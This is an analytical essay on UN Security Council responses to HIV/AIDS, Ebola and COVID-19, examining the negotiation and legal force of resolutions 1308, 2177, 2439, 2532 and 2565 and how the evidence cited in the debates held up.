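Paragraph 3 has the most force. The Charter obliges the Secretary-General to carry out the tasks the Council gives him, so a "request" to him works much like an instruction. The language for states is far softer, with paragraph 2 only encouraging "interested" governments to "consider" a strategy.

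The sponsors and the UN made this sound stronger than it was. Piot told the Council that the draft "urges all Member States to institute" voluntary testing, and Holbrooke described it similarly. The United Nations (2000) press release also used "urged", but kept the word "consider". Holbrooke added that the draft asked the Secretary-General to find ways to track countries' policies in their armed forces. The closest provision is paragraph 5, which gives the job to UNAIDS and limits it to states that want to take part.

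The words "voluntary and confidential" appear twice in the resolution, and Piot gave a medical reason for them as well as the legal one. He said that testing people without their consent had not been shown to serve public health and often drove the epidemic underground. The United States itself tested every soldier it sent abroad and kept those with HIV at home. Uganda's delegate backed the resolution on the condition that poor countries got help with testing, saying that the appeal might otherwise fall on "very infertile ground".

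The Council does not state anywhere in the resolution that peacekeepers spread HIV, although this was Holbrooke's original worry. Paragraph 1 is about the danger to the peacekeepers. Troop contributors were unlikely to welcome a text that accused their soldiers, and the training clause covers the point with the word "spread" without blaming anyone.

Treatment received the weakest response from the Council. Namibia, Zimbabwe, Malaysia and others had spoken at length about drug prices that their citizens, or those of other poor countries, could not afford, but the Council only expressed keen interest in more discussion.

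In resolution 1308, the UN Security Council did not determine that AIDS was a threat to peace or impose any binding measure on states, and it never used the verb "decides". But on the day of the vote, Piot told members that AIDS now counted as a threat to world peace, which no earlier health or development problem had done. Many people have since described the resolution as if the Council itself had called AIDS a threat to peace.

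### From the review meeting to resolution 1983

Five months after the vote, Holbrooke told reporters that the UN's peacekeeping department was "trying very hard" with the training but had not yet set up a separate unit for it (*Implementation of Resolution 1308 on AIDS*, 2000).

The Council held a review meeting on 19 January 2001, the day before the Clinton administration left office. The head of the peacekeeping department and Piot reported on what they had done. Aita (2001) noted in *Security Council Discusses Connection Between Peacekeepers, HIV/AIDS* that this was the Council's third discussion of AIDS in just over a year. Members also used the meeting to thank Holbrooke. The agenda item was the same as in July, so the Council was now reviewing a peacekeeping program rather than debating whether AIDS belonged before the Council.

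The Council continued to address HIV/AIDS after the issue's sponsor left, but gave it much less time. It issued presidential statements in 2001 and 2005 and did not adopt a second resolution until 7 June 2011. Gabon held the presidency that month and timed the meeting for the day before a General Assembly summit on AIDS.

Resolution 1983, also unanimous, kept the focus on peacekeeping but broadened it. In 2000 the Council had treated peacekeepers mainly as people at risk. In 2011 it recognized that peacekeeping missions could contribute to the response to HIV in the countries where they serve. It encouraged missions to include HIV prevention, treatment, care and voluntary testing in their existing tasks, such as helping to reform armies and police forces and returning fighters to civilian life. The resolution also addressed sexual violence in conflict and the burden of HIV on women and girls,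 which resolution 1308 had left out. It asked the Secretary-General to consider the needs of people with HIV in his work on preventing conflict and rebuilding afterward. Like resolution 1308, it could not be enforced against states.

### How the claims of 2000 held up

Speakers at the Security Council in 2000 relied on three claims: that African armies had very high infection rates, that AIDS could bring down states, and that peacekeepers were spreading the virus. Researchers later found the evidence for all three weaker than the speakers had suggested.

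The figures on HIV in armies were poorly sourced. Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins reviewed the evidence for UNAIDS and reported in *HIV/AIDS and Security* (2006) that much of it consisted of "factoids", guesses that had come to be accepted as fact through repetition. The Council's records contain what looks like an example. In January 2000 van Walsum cited UNAIDS for the claim that HIV infection among soldiers might be two to five times the civilian rate. In July Malaysia's ambassador gave the same ratio, from a UN report, for sexually transmitted diseases in general. A high rate of syphilis or gonorrhea in an army does not establish how many of its soldiers have HIV.

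In *AIDS, Security and the Military in Africa* (2006), Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae, a former chief of staff of the Ethiopian army, found that soldiers do not always have higher HIV rates than civilians. Many recruits are young men from the countryside, who are less likely than older or urban men to have the virus when they enlist. Their risk after that depends on where the army posts them, how it manages them and how far the epidemic has advanced. Some armies did have very high rates, so the Canadian figure of 20 to 40 percent may have been right for particular forces, but it was a bad guide to African armies in general.

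Malawi's delegate challenged the claim about state collapse at the July 2000 meeting, pointing out that the worst-hit countries, which he listed as Malawi, Botswana, Zimbabwe and South Africa, had been stable for at least a decade. If AIDS caused war, it should have been most likely to do so in those countries. Some of the forecasts were also implausible. Canada's delegate had said in January that a third to a half of Africans working in health, education, security and the civil service would probably die of AIDS within five to ten years. According to Piot's July figures, more than a tenth of adults had the virus in only 16 African countries, so the forecast could not have been right for the continent as a whole.

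AIDS went on to kill millions of people in southern Africa, but no state there collapsed because of it. Whiteside and his co-authors found little evidence that the epidemic would cause armies or governments to fail. But antiretroviral drugs reached millions of Africans from the mid-2000s on, so nobody knows what an untreated epidemic would have done to those states over a longer period.

Evidence on peacekeepers is the weakest of all. Soldiers on UN missions have caught HIV and have certainly passed it on, and Holbrooke was right to find the risk troubling. But researchers have rarely had the data to measure the soldiers' effect on an epidemic. They would need to know who had the virus on arrival and on departure, and how it was spreading among local people over the same period. In Cambodia, the case Holbrooke knew, the virus was already spreading through the sex trade, which makes it hard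 to tell how much the mission contributed.

Even the claim that war spreads AIDS turned out to be less certain than nearly every speaker assumed. In a 2007 review for *The Lancet*, Paul Spiegel and colleagues examined surveys from seven African countries affected by conflict and found too little evidence to say that conflict raises HIV infection rates. War can also slow the spread of a virus by cutting off roads, trade and travel.

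In *HIV, AIDS and Security* (2010), Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton concluded that the links were more complicated, and varied more from case to case, than the early claims had allowed. Wibisono's remark in January 2000 about the lack of direct study was probably the most accurate statement about the evidence that day. Narrowing the subject had one unplanned benefit. Training soldiers to avoid HIV is sensible whether or not AIDS topples governments, so the operative part of resolution 1308 still made sense after the arguments that had brought AIDS before the Council came into doubt.

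### Elbe's case for and against calling AIDS a security issue

In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), Stefan Elbe, a scholar of health and security, asked whether presenting the disease as a security threat would be a good idea even if the evidence had been better. He saw a real case for it, because security language gets the attention of heads of government who leave health to their health ministers, and it can raise money that appeals to compassion have not.

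His first objection is that security language moves the response away from civil society and toward armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. His second is that when governments treat a disease as a threat, they tend to help others only as far as their own interests require, and they have a reason to look after soldiers and elites first because those groups keep the state secure. He also feared that describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would undo years of work to make living with HIV seem normal.

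Resolution 1308's drafters guarded against coercion by insisting that testing be voluntary and confidential. But Elbe's worry that soldiers would come first fits the operative part almost exactly, since the Council made practical recommendations for uniformed personnel and only expressed interest in treatment for everyone else. Holbrooke also told members in July that US congressional negotiators had just agreed to include $10 million in the defense budget for HIV work with foreign militaries.

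The January debate gives evidence that Council attention could both increase and reduce the stigma of HIV. Gore called AIDS a "global aggressor", and Mark Malloch Brown, the head of the UN Development Programme, called it the world's most dangerous insurgency. People with HIV might reasonably have wondered whether they were being counted as part of the enemy. But Greenstock thought the meeting was reducing stigma, because some African governments that would not admit they had a problem would now hear the Council discuss it openly.

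Elbe did not think securitization theory could resolve the dilemma. He advised people who link AIDS to security to do so in ways that minimize these dangers.

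## Getting an emergency declared a threat to peace: Ebola in 2014

In September 2014 the Security Council went from a first draft on Ebola to a unanimous vote in less than three days. Resolution 2177 determined that the scale of the outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, a finding the Council had avoided making about AIDS in 2000. Russia and China, which had stayed silent in the 2000 debates on AIDS, co-sponsored the text. But almost six months had passed since laboratories confirmed the virus, and for most of that time Council members had left Ebola to the health agencies.

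### From the first cases to the vote

Ebola is often fatal and spreads through the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. The West African epidemic began in Guinea in late 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. By early April the World Health Organization (WHO) was also reporting on Liberia and Sierra Leone.

Most of the dates below come from Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014), published the day before the vote. The case counts are WHO's running totals, which included suspected cases. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, told the Council they were vast underestimates.

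| Date in 2014 | Event | Cases (deaths) reported around then |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Guinea notifies WHO of the outbreak | 49 (29) |
| 20 June | The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) calls the epidemic "totally out of control" | 528 (337) |
| 9 July | Council members express "deep concern" in a press statement on West Africa | |
| 8 August | WHO declares an international public health emergency | 1,711 (932) |
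| 16–20 August | Unrest over Ebola in Monrovia, Liberia's capital | |
| 28 August | WHO publishes a response plan that assumes 20,000 cases | 3,069 (1,552) |
| 29 August | The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone ask for a UN resolution | |
| 2 September | MSF appeals to governments at a UN briefing | More than 3,500 (1,900) |
| 9 September | The United States proposes an emergency Council meeting | |
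| 15 September | The Council extends its mission in Liberia; the United States circulates a draft on Ebola that night | |
| 16 September | Members hold their only full round of negotiations | 4,985 (2,461) |
| 18 September | The Council adopts resolution 2177 | More than 5,500 (2,500) |

The July press statement came out of a routine meeting on the UN's West Africa office and also covered other subjects. According to Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014), governments still broadly saw Ebola as a health crisis at that point, though MSF had raised the alarm weeks earlier.

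Events in Liberia changed that. The Council had kept peacekeepers there since the civil war ended in 2003 and was gradually withdrawing them. On 16 August protesters in Monrovia overran an isolation center, and 17 patients escaped. The government then sealed off West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people. Four days later residents clashed with security forces, who used tear gas and live ammunition, and a boy died.

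Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had just recommended that the withdrawal continue on schedule. Less than two weeks later he reversed himself and asked the Council to extend the mission unchanged for three months. Some countries that supplied its troops were talking about taking them home. Ebola had therefore become a problem for the Council's own mission, and the Council had to decide what to do with the mission by the end of September.

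On 9 September Karin Landgren, who headed the mission, told the Council that the epidemic was "the gravest threat to the country since the war". In the closed consultations that followed, the American ambassador, Samantha Power, suggested an emergency meeting on Ebola. The United States held the Council presidency that month, so she could schedule one herself. The Global Observatory, a website of the International Peace Institute, points out that WHO's director-general has no formal power to recommend a subject to the Council, directly or through the Secretary-General, so a Council member had to raise Ebola.

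In their letter of 29 August, shortly before the vote, the three presidents wrote that canceled flights and closed borders amounted to "virtual economic sanctions and trade embargos" on their countries. Four days later Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, told UN members that the world was losing the fight against the epidemic and asked governments to send their civilian and military teams trained for biological disasters. MSF normally keeps its distance from armies, so the request was unusual, and it probably made a security response easier to defend. By the time of the vote, after a request from Liberia, the United States had announced that it would deploy some 3,000 military personnel and had plans for 17 treatment centers.

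### Why agreement came so quickly

The affected governments had asked for a resolution, which removed the usual worry about interference in domestic affairs. Their foreign ministers came to New York for the meeting and thanked the Council for the text. Any other government would have found it awkward to object on their behalf.

The Council also had years of its own work to protect. Liberia still hosted UN peacekeepers. Sierra Leone had hosted them too, and the UN closed its last political office there in March 2014, just as the epidemic was becoming known. All three countries were on the agenda of the Peacebuilding Commission, a UN body that supports countries coming out of conflict. The delegates of France, Rwanda and South Korea all cited this recent history when they explained why Ebola was a matter for the Council.

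No permanent member had to defend its own conduct, because no government's policy had caused the outbreak. "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries," Sierra Leone's foreign minister said. The drafters criticized only governments that had closed their borders or banned travel, and did not name them. Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire had closed borders in August, but the Council used the preamble to acknowledge their help in getting aid through.

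Supporting the draft also required little of most governments, since the Council wanted aid from them and let them decide how much to give. The United States invited speakers to announce contributions during the debate, which gave them a chance to look generous. Russia's delegate described a team of epidemic specialists that his country had sent to Guinea, and China's delegate described the expertise and supplies that China was providing. The United Nations summary of the meeting does not record either of them discussing whether a disease could threaten international peace.

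Russia had raised that question in private. It had concerns about the American draft, which described the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak as a threat to international peace and security. After talks between the two governments, the Americans kept the word "threat" and added "in Africa" after "outbreak". The change made no practical difference to the response in West Africa, but it made the finding harder to reuse, because the Council had applied it to one outbreak of unprecedented size on one continent and not to Ebola or epidemics in general.

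Power announced 130 co-sponsors in the debate, and the official draft that the UN Security Council (2014) reissued the following day lists 134, a record at the time. They include all fifteen Council members, so 119 of the sponsors had no seat on the Council.

Governments could co-sponsor the resolution without agreeing with all of it. Colombia was a co-sponsor, yet its delegate said in the debate that the situation "cannot be characterized as a threat to international peace and security in general". Wilson, who quotes the remark, notes that the overwhelming majority of speakers disagreed. Still, a government that wanted to help West Africa could only co-sponsor the whole text or not co-sponsor at all. The list of 134 co-sponsors is therefore good evidence of support for an Ebola response, but weaker evidence of support for a wider definition of security.

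### What the Council asked for

The Council determined without qualification, in the preamble, that the outbreak was a threat to peace. Just before that, it states that the outbreak "is undermining the stability of the most affected countries" and may lead to more civil unrest "unless contained".

In the best-known operative paragraph, the fourth, the Council "calls on" states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolate the affected countries. Australia's ambassador explained in the debate that the blanket restrictions governments had imposed to contain the virus made it harder to fly in the doctors and supplies needed to contain it. The word "general" left room for narrower precautions, such as screening passengers. The Council also called on airlines and shipping companies to keep their routes open. *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola*, a post on the international law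 blog Opinio Juris, cited this as a sign that the Council was increasingly willing to address private companies directly.

In other paragraphs, the Council:

- encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis, isolation, treatment and public education;
- called on other states to send field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff;
- called for arrangements to evacuate health workers who fell ill, so that more of them would be willing to go;
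- requested the Secretary-General to help speed up the work of UN agencies, and encouraged WHO to strengthen its technical leadership.

The Council also "urges" states to follow WHO's temporary recommendations on Ebola. WHO issues these after declaring an emergency under the International Health Regulations, the international rules on the spread of disease. The recommendations are not binding, and the Council did not make them binding. WHO lawyers Burci and Quirin (2014) reported two months later, in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations*, that compliance was uneven, especially with the advice against closing borders and suspending flights.

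### What the threat determination did in law

When the Council intends to bind states, it usually determines that there is a threat to the peace, adds the words "Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter", and then "decides" what states must do. In resolution 2177 it took only the first step and never mentioned Chapter VII. Lawyers have read the resolution in at least three ways.

Opinio Juris described the resolution as adopted under Chapter VI, apparently because of Russia's concerns. The soft operative verbs support this view, and Security Council Report wrote before the vote that the draft was "not under Chapter VII". But the Council could leave out Chapter VII without acting under Chapter VI, and the word "determining" in the key sentence comes from Article 39, which is in Chapter VII. If the members had wanted a Chapter VI text, they could have written "likely to endanger", as they did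 for COVID-19 six years later.

Pavone took another view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (2016). He accepted that the Council had classified Ebola as a threat under Article 39, but argued that it then only recommended provisional measures under Article 40, which are meant to stop a situation from getting worse. The paragraph on travel restrictions nearly fits that description, because the Council was asking particular governments to undo something harmful. The rest of the resolution does not fit Article 40, which is addressed to "the parties concerned" and was written for disputes in which each side has claims to preserve. Airlines, WHO and states that might donate a field hospital are not parties to a dispute.

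Other writers think the resolution did widen the scope of Article 39. Wilson sees it as part of a longer trend in which the Council has given more weight to "human security", the safety of people as well as states. He finds six themes in what governments and officials said about Ebola: its complexity, its economic damage, its effects on health and food supplies, its potential to spread, the shared interest in stopping it, and the danger to countries recovering from war. Burci and Quirin also think the determination points to Chapter VII as the legal basis, but they caution that it appears only in the preamble and that the Council took no enforcement action.

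The first caution carries little weight, because the Council normally puts its threat determinations in the preamble, including those that lead to sanctions. The second is true but not decisive. Under Article 39, once the Council has determined that a threat exists, it "shall make recommendations, or decide what measures shall be taken". The article therefore expressly allows a threat determination followed only by recommendations, and this is the simplest reading of resolution 2177. The Council widened what it was willing to call a threat, but states remained as free as before to ignore its advice.

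It is less clear how far the resolution widened that range. Burci and Quirin describe it as the first in which the Council treated a disease outbreak "as such" as a threat to peace. The wording supports their reading, since it identifies the threat as the extent of the outbreak rather than the unrest it might cause. But the paragraph just before that determination is about stability, and the affected countries had recently had civil wars. A skeptical government could plausibly argue that the same epidemic in a stable, wealthy country would not have qualified.

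The legal basis would have mattered in practice if members had wanted to adopt binding measures. Burci and Quirin doubt that such measures would have helped much, since the Council cannot enforce anything against a virus. The Council could, however, have ordered governments that had closed their borders to reopen them, though such an order would probably not have drawn 134 sponsors. In 2004, a UN panel had made nearly the opposite suggestion, that the Council might work with WHO to enforce quarantines under Chapter VII.

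### UNMEER and the General Assembly

The Council did not create the UN's Ebola mission, and Resolution 2177 does not mention it, but people often give the Council credit for it. CIDRAP's *UN Security Council adopts special mission for Ebola*, a news report from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, makes this mistake in its headline. The mistake is easy to make because Ban announced the mission in the Council chamber on the day of the vote.

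Ban had written to the presidents of the Council and the General Assembly on 17 September to tell them he would set up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, or UNMEER. On 19 September the Assembly adopted resolution 69/1, asking him to take the steps needed to set up the mission promptly. The Assembly's support mattered because it controls the UN's budget. Some governments also preferred on principle that the Assembly handle the matter. Argentina's delegate, who voted for the Council's resolution, said the Assembly should take responsibility for responding to Ban's proposal.

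Ban called UNMEER an emergency health mission, a new kind of body for the UN that was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission. He ran it under his own authority. Its job was to coordinate the UN agencies working on the outbreak, with WHO leading on the medical side. Ban gave it five aims: to stop the outbreak, treat the infected, ensure essential services, preserve stability and prevent further outbreaks. He told the Council that assistance had to grow about twentyfold and would cost almost $1 billion over the next few months.

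The Council raised the political alarm and called Ebola a "threat", the Secretary-General ran the operation, and the Assembly backed it and could fund it. In October Council members asked that UN peacekeeping and political missions in West Africa help UNMEER when it requested support. In November the Council repeated in a presidential statement that Ebola was a threat to international peace and security, according to Security Council Report's *S/PRST/2014/24* (2014). Ban closed UNMEER at the end of July 2015, and how much the mission did to end the epidemic is still disputed.

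### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2018 to 2026

The Council did not make the same finding about the next big outbreak. In August 2018 health officials confirmed Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups were attacking civilians and disrupting the medical response. On 30 October the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2439 on the outbreak. The outbreak had fewer than 300 known cases at that point, and WHO had decided two weeks earlier not to declare an international emergency.

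In resolution 2439 the Council condemned the attacks and demanded safe access for medical and humanitarian workers. It expressed grave concern about the outbreak but did not determine that the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. The Council's concern in Congo was that violence would spread the disease, whereas in 2014 it had feared that Ebola would lead to renewed conflict in West Africa. It also had less need for a new determination, because it already treated the Congolese conflict as a threat to peace and had peacekeepers there under a Chapter VII mandate.

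The Council acted much earlier in the epidemic than it had in 2014. It could also make demands of the armed groups, an option it would not have had if the virus had been the only threat. It returned to the subject in a presidential statement in August 2019, two weeks after WHO finally declared an emergency. More than 2,200 people had died by the time the outbreak ended in June 2020.

A worse outbreak began in the country in mid-May 2026 and also reached Uganda. According to the United Nations' *Spotlight on the Ebola Outbreak*, it involves the Bundibugyo species of the virus, which has no vaccine or specific treatment, and WHO has again declared an international emergency. By 25 August there were 5,713 confirmed cases and 2,744 deaths, slightly more than the totals Chan gave the Council on the day of the 2014 vote. Xinhua's *UN chief regrets lack of int'l attention to Ebola, calls for action*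 (2026) reported that António Guterres, by then Secretary-General, called it the fastest-growing Ebola epidemic on record and complained of a "virus of indifference". Governments had provided 48 percent of the $2.13 billion the UN had asked for.

The Council's 2014 determination that Ebola was a threat to peace did not guarantee attention to later Ebola epidemics. When the Council met on the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 29 September 2026, the agenda covered both Ebola and the war. Global Issues' *DRC peace deals fail to halt fighting as Ebola deepens crisis* (2026) predicted that ambassadors would concentrate on monitoring a ceasefire, tensions with Rwanda and the outbreak. By 17 November, WHO (2026) was reporting more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces.

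## Agreeing a text when permanent members are in dispute: COVID-19 in 2020

The Security Council took much longer to respond to COVID-19 than to Ebola, although COVID-19 killed far more people. In 2014 it adopted its Ebola resolution 41 days after WHO declared an international emergency. In 2020 it took 153 days after the equivalent declaration to adopt resolution 2532 on COVID-19. For most of that time the United States and China were arguing about who was responsible for the pandemic. The resolution was adopted on 1 July, sixteen weeks after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic and one hundred days after Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire. By then the virus had killed more than half a million people, according to UN News' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020).

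### The first weeks

China held the Council presidency in March. On 2 March reporters asked its ambassador, Zhang Jun, whether the Council would discuss the virus. He replied that members generally saw no reason to panic and that the virus was not on the agenda, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Work Programme for March*. He also said it was a matter of global public health and outside the Council's geopolitical scope. Other members could have asked for a meeting and pressed for a procedural vote, which China could not have vetoed, but none forced a vote that month.

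Some of the early delay was practical. UN headquarters closed to all but essential staff on 16 March, and Council members did not settle on a written voting procedure until 27 March. They could hardly have adopted a resolution much before April, even if they had agreed on one.

On 18 March Estonia, an elected member, proposed a press statement. China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic was related to international peace and security, and whether the Council should comment on the global economy, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020).

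Around the same time, French President Emmanuel Macron started talks among the five permanent members on a resolution calling for a worldwide ceasefire. These stalled for a different reason. *US bid to single out China over coronavirus stalls at UN* (Wainer and Wadhams, 2020) reported on 27 March that the United States wanted the text to state that the virus came from Wuhan, China, and that China had made the outbreak worse. According to Fox News' *Coronavirus crisis sparks new tensions between US and China*, a State Department official said that China's "mishandling of the outbreak" was itself a threat to international peace and security and that all Council members had to recognize this.

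The official used the Charter's vocabulary, but the threat he or she meant was the conduct of a permanent member, China. Any Chinese government would have vetoed a resolution that said so.

### Two drafts and one meeting

With the permanent members deadlocked, Tunisia circulated a draft among the ten elected members at the end of March. It endorsed Guterres's ceasefire appeal and avoided the subject of the virus's origins, but the elected members soon disagreed about sanctions. Guterres had suggested that governments waive sanctions that could weaken a country's response to the virus, and South Africa wanted the draft to reflect this. European members answered that the United States would never accept it. They also worried about the European Union's own sanctions, which they said already had humanitarian exemptions.

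Nine of the ten elected members, all except South Africa, had meanwhile asked for a meeting with Guterres. Viet Nam News' *UN chief calls for Security Council unity over pandemic* (2020) reports that Germany led the request. The Council held its first meeting on the pandemic by closed video link on 9 April. Pavone writes that Guterres acted under Article 99, the Secretary-General's power to bring a matter to the Council, but the elected members' request was enough to secure the meeting.

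Guterres told members that the pandemic was a "significant threat to the maintenance of international peace and security". Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020) lists the eight dangers he described. He warned that governments could lose authority if citizens thought they had mishandled the disease, if their economies collapsed or if they postponed elections. Terrorists and people considering a biological attack might take advantage of the confusion. Peace talks could also stall, and human rights could suffer.

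Afterwards, members agreed on a few lines for the press, supporting the Secretary-General's efforts and recalling "the need for unity and solidarity". This was the first time the Council had spoken collectively about the pandemic, 29 days after WHO declared it. According to SABC News, China was still arguing that the subject was outside the Council's mandate, and the United States was still insisting that any text mention where the virus came from.

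Shortly after the meeting, South Africa blocked the elected members' draft in a disagreement over sanctions. Belgium and Germany then agreed to add the language South Africa wanted, expecting the permanent members to strike it out later. Estonia did not agree, so the disputed paragraphs stayed in brackets.

France was making more progress. By mid-April it had persuaded both China and the United States to call the virus COVID-19, which ended the argument over the name. It had also won Russian and US support for a general ceasefire by exempting counter-terrorism operations. Pavone notes that both countries had been concerned about their military operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

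### Whether to name the WHO

On 14 April President Donald Trump announced that the United States was suspending its funding of WHO while it reviewed how the agency had handled the pandemic. He accused WHO of playing down the outbreak to protect China. American diplomats then refused to accept any mention of WHO in the resolution, while China insisted on one. The Council had already mentioned the agency in earlier resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola.

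Negotiators had nearly finished both drafts by then. If France and Tunisia had merged them a few weeks sooner, they might have avoided this dispute. They presented a joint text on 23 April. Ten Hove reported in *COVID-19* that a version from that month left the WHO language "to be decided at the end of the negotiation".

The United States offered to withdraw all its other amendments, including a call for more "transparency" aimed at China, if the text left WHO out. Some members cared most about the ceasefire and tried to persuade China to give way. But on 5 May Russia and five elected members (Indonesia, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa and Vietnam) said they wanted WHO named. Several developing countries relied on the agency and feared that leaving it out would send a bad signal during a pandemic.

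Two days later France and Tunisia proposed vaguer wording about the need to support the UN system, "including specialized health agencies". They put the draft under a silence procedure, believing the United States would accept it, but the United States broke the silence on 8 May.

The United States and China blamed each other. A State Department spokesperson told CNN (2020) that China had repeatedly blocked compromises and was using the resolution to spread "false narratives" about its response in Wuhan. The spokesperson said the Council should either limit itself to the ceasefire or adopt a broader text on transparency and accountability. Xinhua's *US responsible for impasse over UN COVID-19 move, says China* (2020) reports a Chinese diplomat's reply that China supported the draft and that the United States had too, until it changed its position. The penholders' own expectations give the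 Chinese account some support. But a ceasefire-only text was a real option. Estonia and Germany proposed one that month, though the Council did not adopt it.

Council members agreed on a solution in June. France and Tunisia proposed that the Council write only that it had "considered" General Assembly resolution 74/270 on global solidarity against COVID-19. That resolution, adopted on 2 April with 188 co-sponsors, acknowledges the "crucial role" of WHO. The other members supported the proposal, the United States approved it, and then China accepted.

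The wording worked because both governments could defend it at home. The Americans could say that the Council's text did not name WHO, and the Chinese that it referred to a resolution praising WHO. Saying that the Council had "considered" that resolution did not commit anyone to anything.

A dispute over sanctions nearly reopened the negotiations at the last minute. The draft had "welcomed" the measures Guterres proposed for countries in conflict, including his suggestion about waiving sanctions. At the request of the United States, France and Tunisia changed this to "recognizing". They then put the text in blue on 28 June without another silence procedure, so a member could no longer hold it up just by objecting. Russia said it would submit amendments but did not, and all fifteen members voted in favor.

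### What resolution 2532 asks for

In the first of the two main paragraphs, the Council "demands a general and immediate cessation of hostilities", but only in situations on its agenda, such as Syria, Libya and Yemen. In the second, it addresses all parties to armed conflicts, but only "calls upon" them to observe a humanitarian pause of at least 90 consecutive days so that aid workers can deliver supplies and evacuate the sick. The pause in an earlier draft was 30 days, which some members thought too short to be useful.

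The third paragraph exempts military operations against Islamic State, Al-Qaida, the Al-Nusra Front, their associates and other terrorist groups that the Council has designated. The designation requirement means that a government could not claim the exemption just by calling its armed opponents terrorists, as many governments do. It could still claim that a particular attack was aimed at a listed group, and outsiders would have struggled to disprove this in a war like Syria's, where listed and unlisted groups fought close together.

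Most of the rest is addressed to the Secretary-General. The Council asks him to speed up the UN's response, report on how the pandemic is affecting peace operations, and have peacekeepers help host governments contain the virus. It also asks for more training so that peacekeepers do not spread COVID-19, much as it asked for training on HIV in 2000.

The full text, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020), omits requests the Council had made in 2014, when it called on governments to lift general travel bans and to send doctors and laboratories. Travel bans were far more widespread in 2020, but the Council dealt largely with war zones and UN missions. It also did not mention what it might do if the fighting continued, which Pavone considers a serious gap. By August, Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus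 Response* (2020) was reporting that the ceasefire appeal had "fallen flat".

### Why the threshold was lower than for Ebola

The drafters seem to have worked from the Ebola resolution. They kept its phrase "unprecedented extent" but changed "determining" to "considering" and "constitutes a threat" to "is likely to endanger", so they almost certainly weakened the wording on purpose.

Any account of why the Council chose milder wording is partly guesswork. China had said from the start that the disease was a public health matter, so it had an obvious interest in milder language. After the State Department's remarks in March, the word "threat" was no longer neutral, and declaring the pandemic a threat to the peace would have raised the question of who caused it. The stronger wording would also have brought the resolution closer to Chapter VII and made the ceasefire demand look more binding.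 That would not have appealed to Russia or the United States, which both had forces in the field.

Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, argues that lawyers overstate the difference between "likely to endanger" and "threat to international peace and security". On this view, the two phrases mean the same thing in the Charter, and both fall short of the "threat to the peace" in Article 39. The Ebola and COVID-19 resolutions would then both rest on the Council's general responsibility under Article 24. Pobjie adds that this responsibility may imply a power to bind states outside Chapter VII, so the ceasefire demand could be binding.

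The first half of this is hard to reconcile with the Council's practice. As Pobjie acknowledges, the Council used the words "threat to international peace and security" about Somalia in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994 and then acted under Chapter VII. Diplomats would also have had little reason to rewrite the Ebola sentence if they thought the two phrases were equivalent. But Pobjie is right that the label does not settle how much the Council can ask for, since the Council made a demand under the weaker label in 2020 after mostly encouraging governments to help under the stronger one in 2014.

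### Resolution 2565 on vaccines

Almost eight months later, the Council adopted a second COVID-19 resolution with very little trouble. The United Kingdom held the presidency in February 2021 and organized an open debate on sharing vaccines fairly. It circulated a draft on 18 February, held one round of expert talks on 22 February and put the text in blue on 25 February, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). Members adopted resolution 2565 unanimously the next day. The UK Foreign Office's *UN Security Council ceasefires resolution passed unanimously* (2021) reports 112 co-sponsors, including all fifteen Council members.

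| | Resolution 2532 (July 2020) | Resolution 2565 (February 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Likely to endanger" | The same |
| Ceasefire in situations on the agenda | Demanded | Demanded again |
| Humanitarian pause in all conflicts | "Calls upon"; at least 90 days | "Demands"; no set length |
| Operations against listed terrorist groups | Exempt | Exempt |
| WHO | Not named | Named, with praise for its "key leadership role" |
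| Follow-up | Updates from the Secretary-General | Reports, and an intention to consider "further measures" where fighting blocks vaccination |

The Council also admitted in the new text that parties had "not fully heeded" its 2020 ceasefire demand.

Members still had reservations, and some of these changed the wording. Russia secured the return of a phrase from resolution 2532 that alludes to Guterres's appeal on sanctions, and developing countries kept out European language on vaccine regulation, according to The Wire. The text in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 26 February 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021) refers three times to the need to "maintain incentives" for developing new health products. This seems intended to reassure governments with large drug industries while India and South Africa were pressing for a waiver of vaccine patents. The Council only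 "invites" rich countries to donate doses.

The Council did not discuss how the resolution was being carried out until 26 July, five months after the vote, when it met in closed session, according to Security Council Report's *Consultations on Resolution 2565 on the Equitable Distribution of the COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021).

### Was blame really the obstacle?

In March, China and South Africa objected that the pandemic did not bear on peace, which helped to block Estonia's press statement. Few members held that view for long. The disputes in April, May and June were about whose conduct the text would criticize or excuse. The United States wanted to hold China responsible for the outbreak and WHO responsible for covering for China. Russia and South Africa wanted the Council to acknowledge that sanctions, many of them American, were making things worse.

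The best competing explanation is that the two governments had become such bitter rivals that they would have fought over any prominent text. This has some support, since the United States also held up joint statements at the G20 and the G7 because it was angry at China and WHO, although China is not a member of the G7. If this explanation is right, the quarrel over Wuhan was a symptom of the rivalry, and more careful drafting would not have saved much time.

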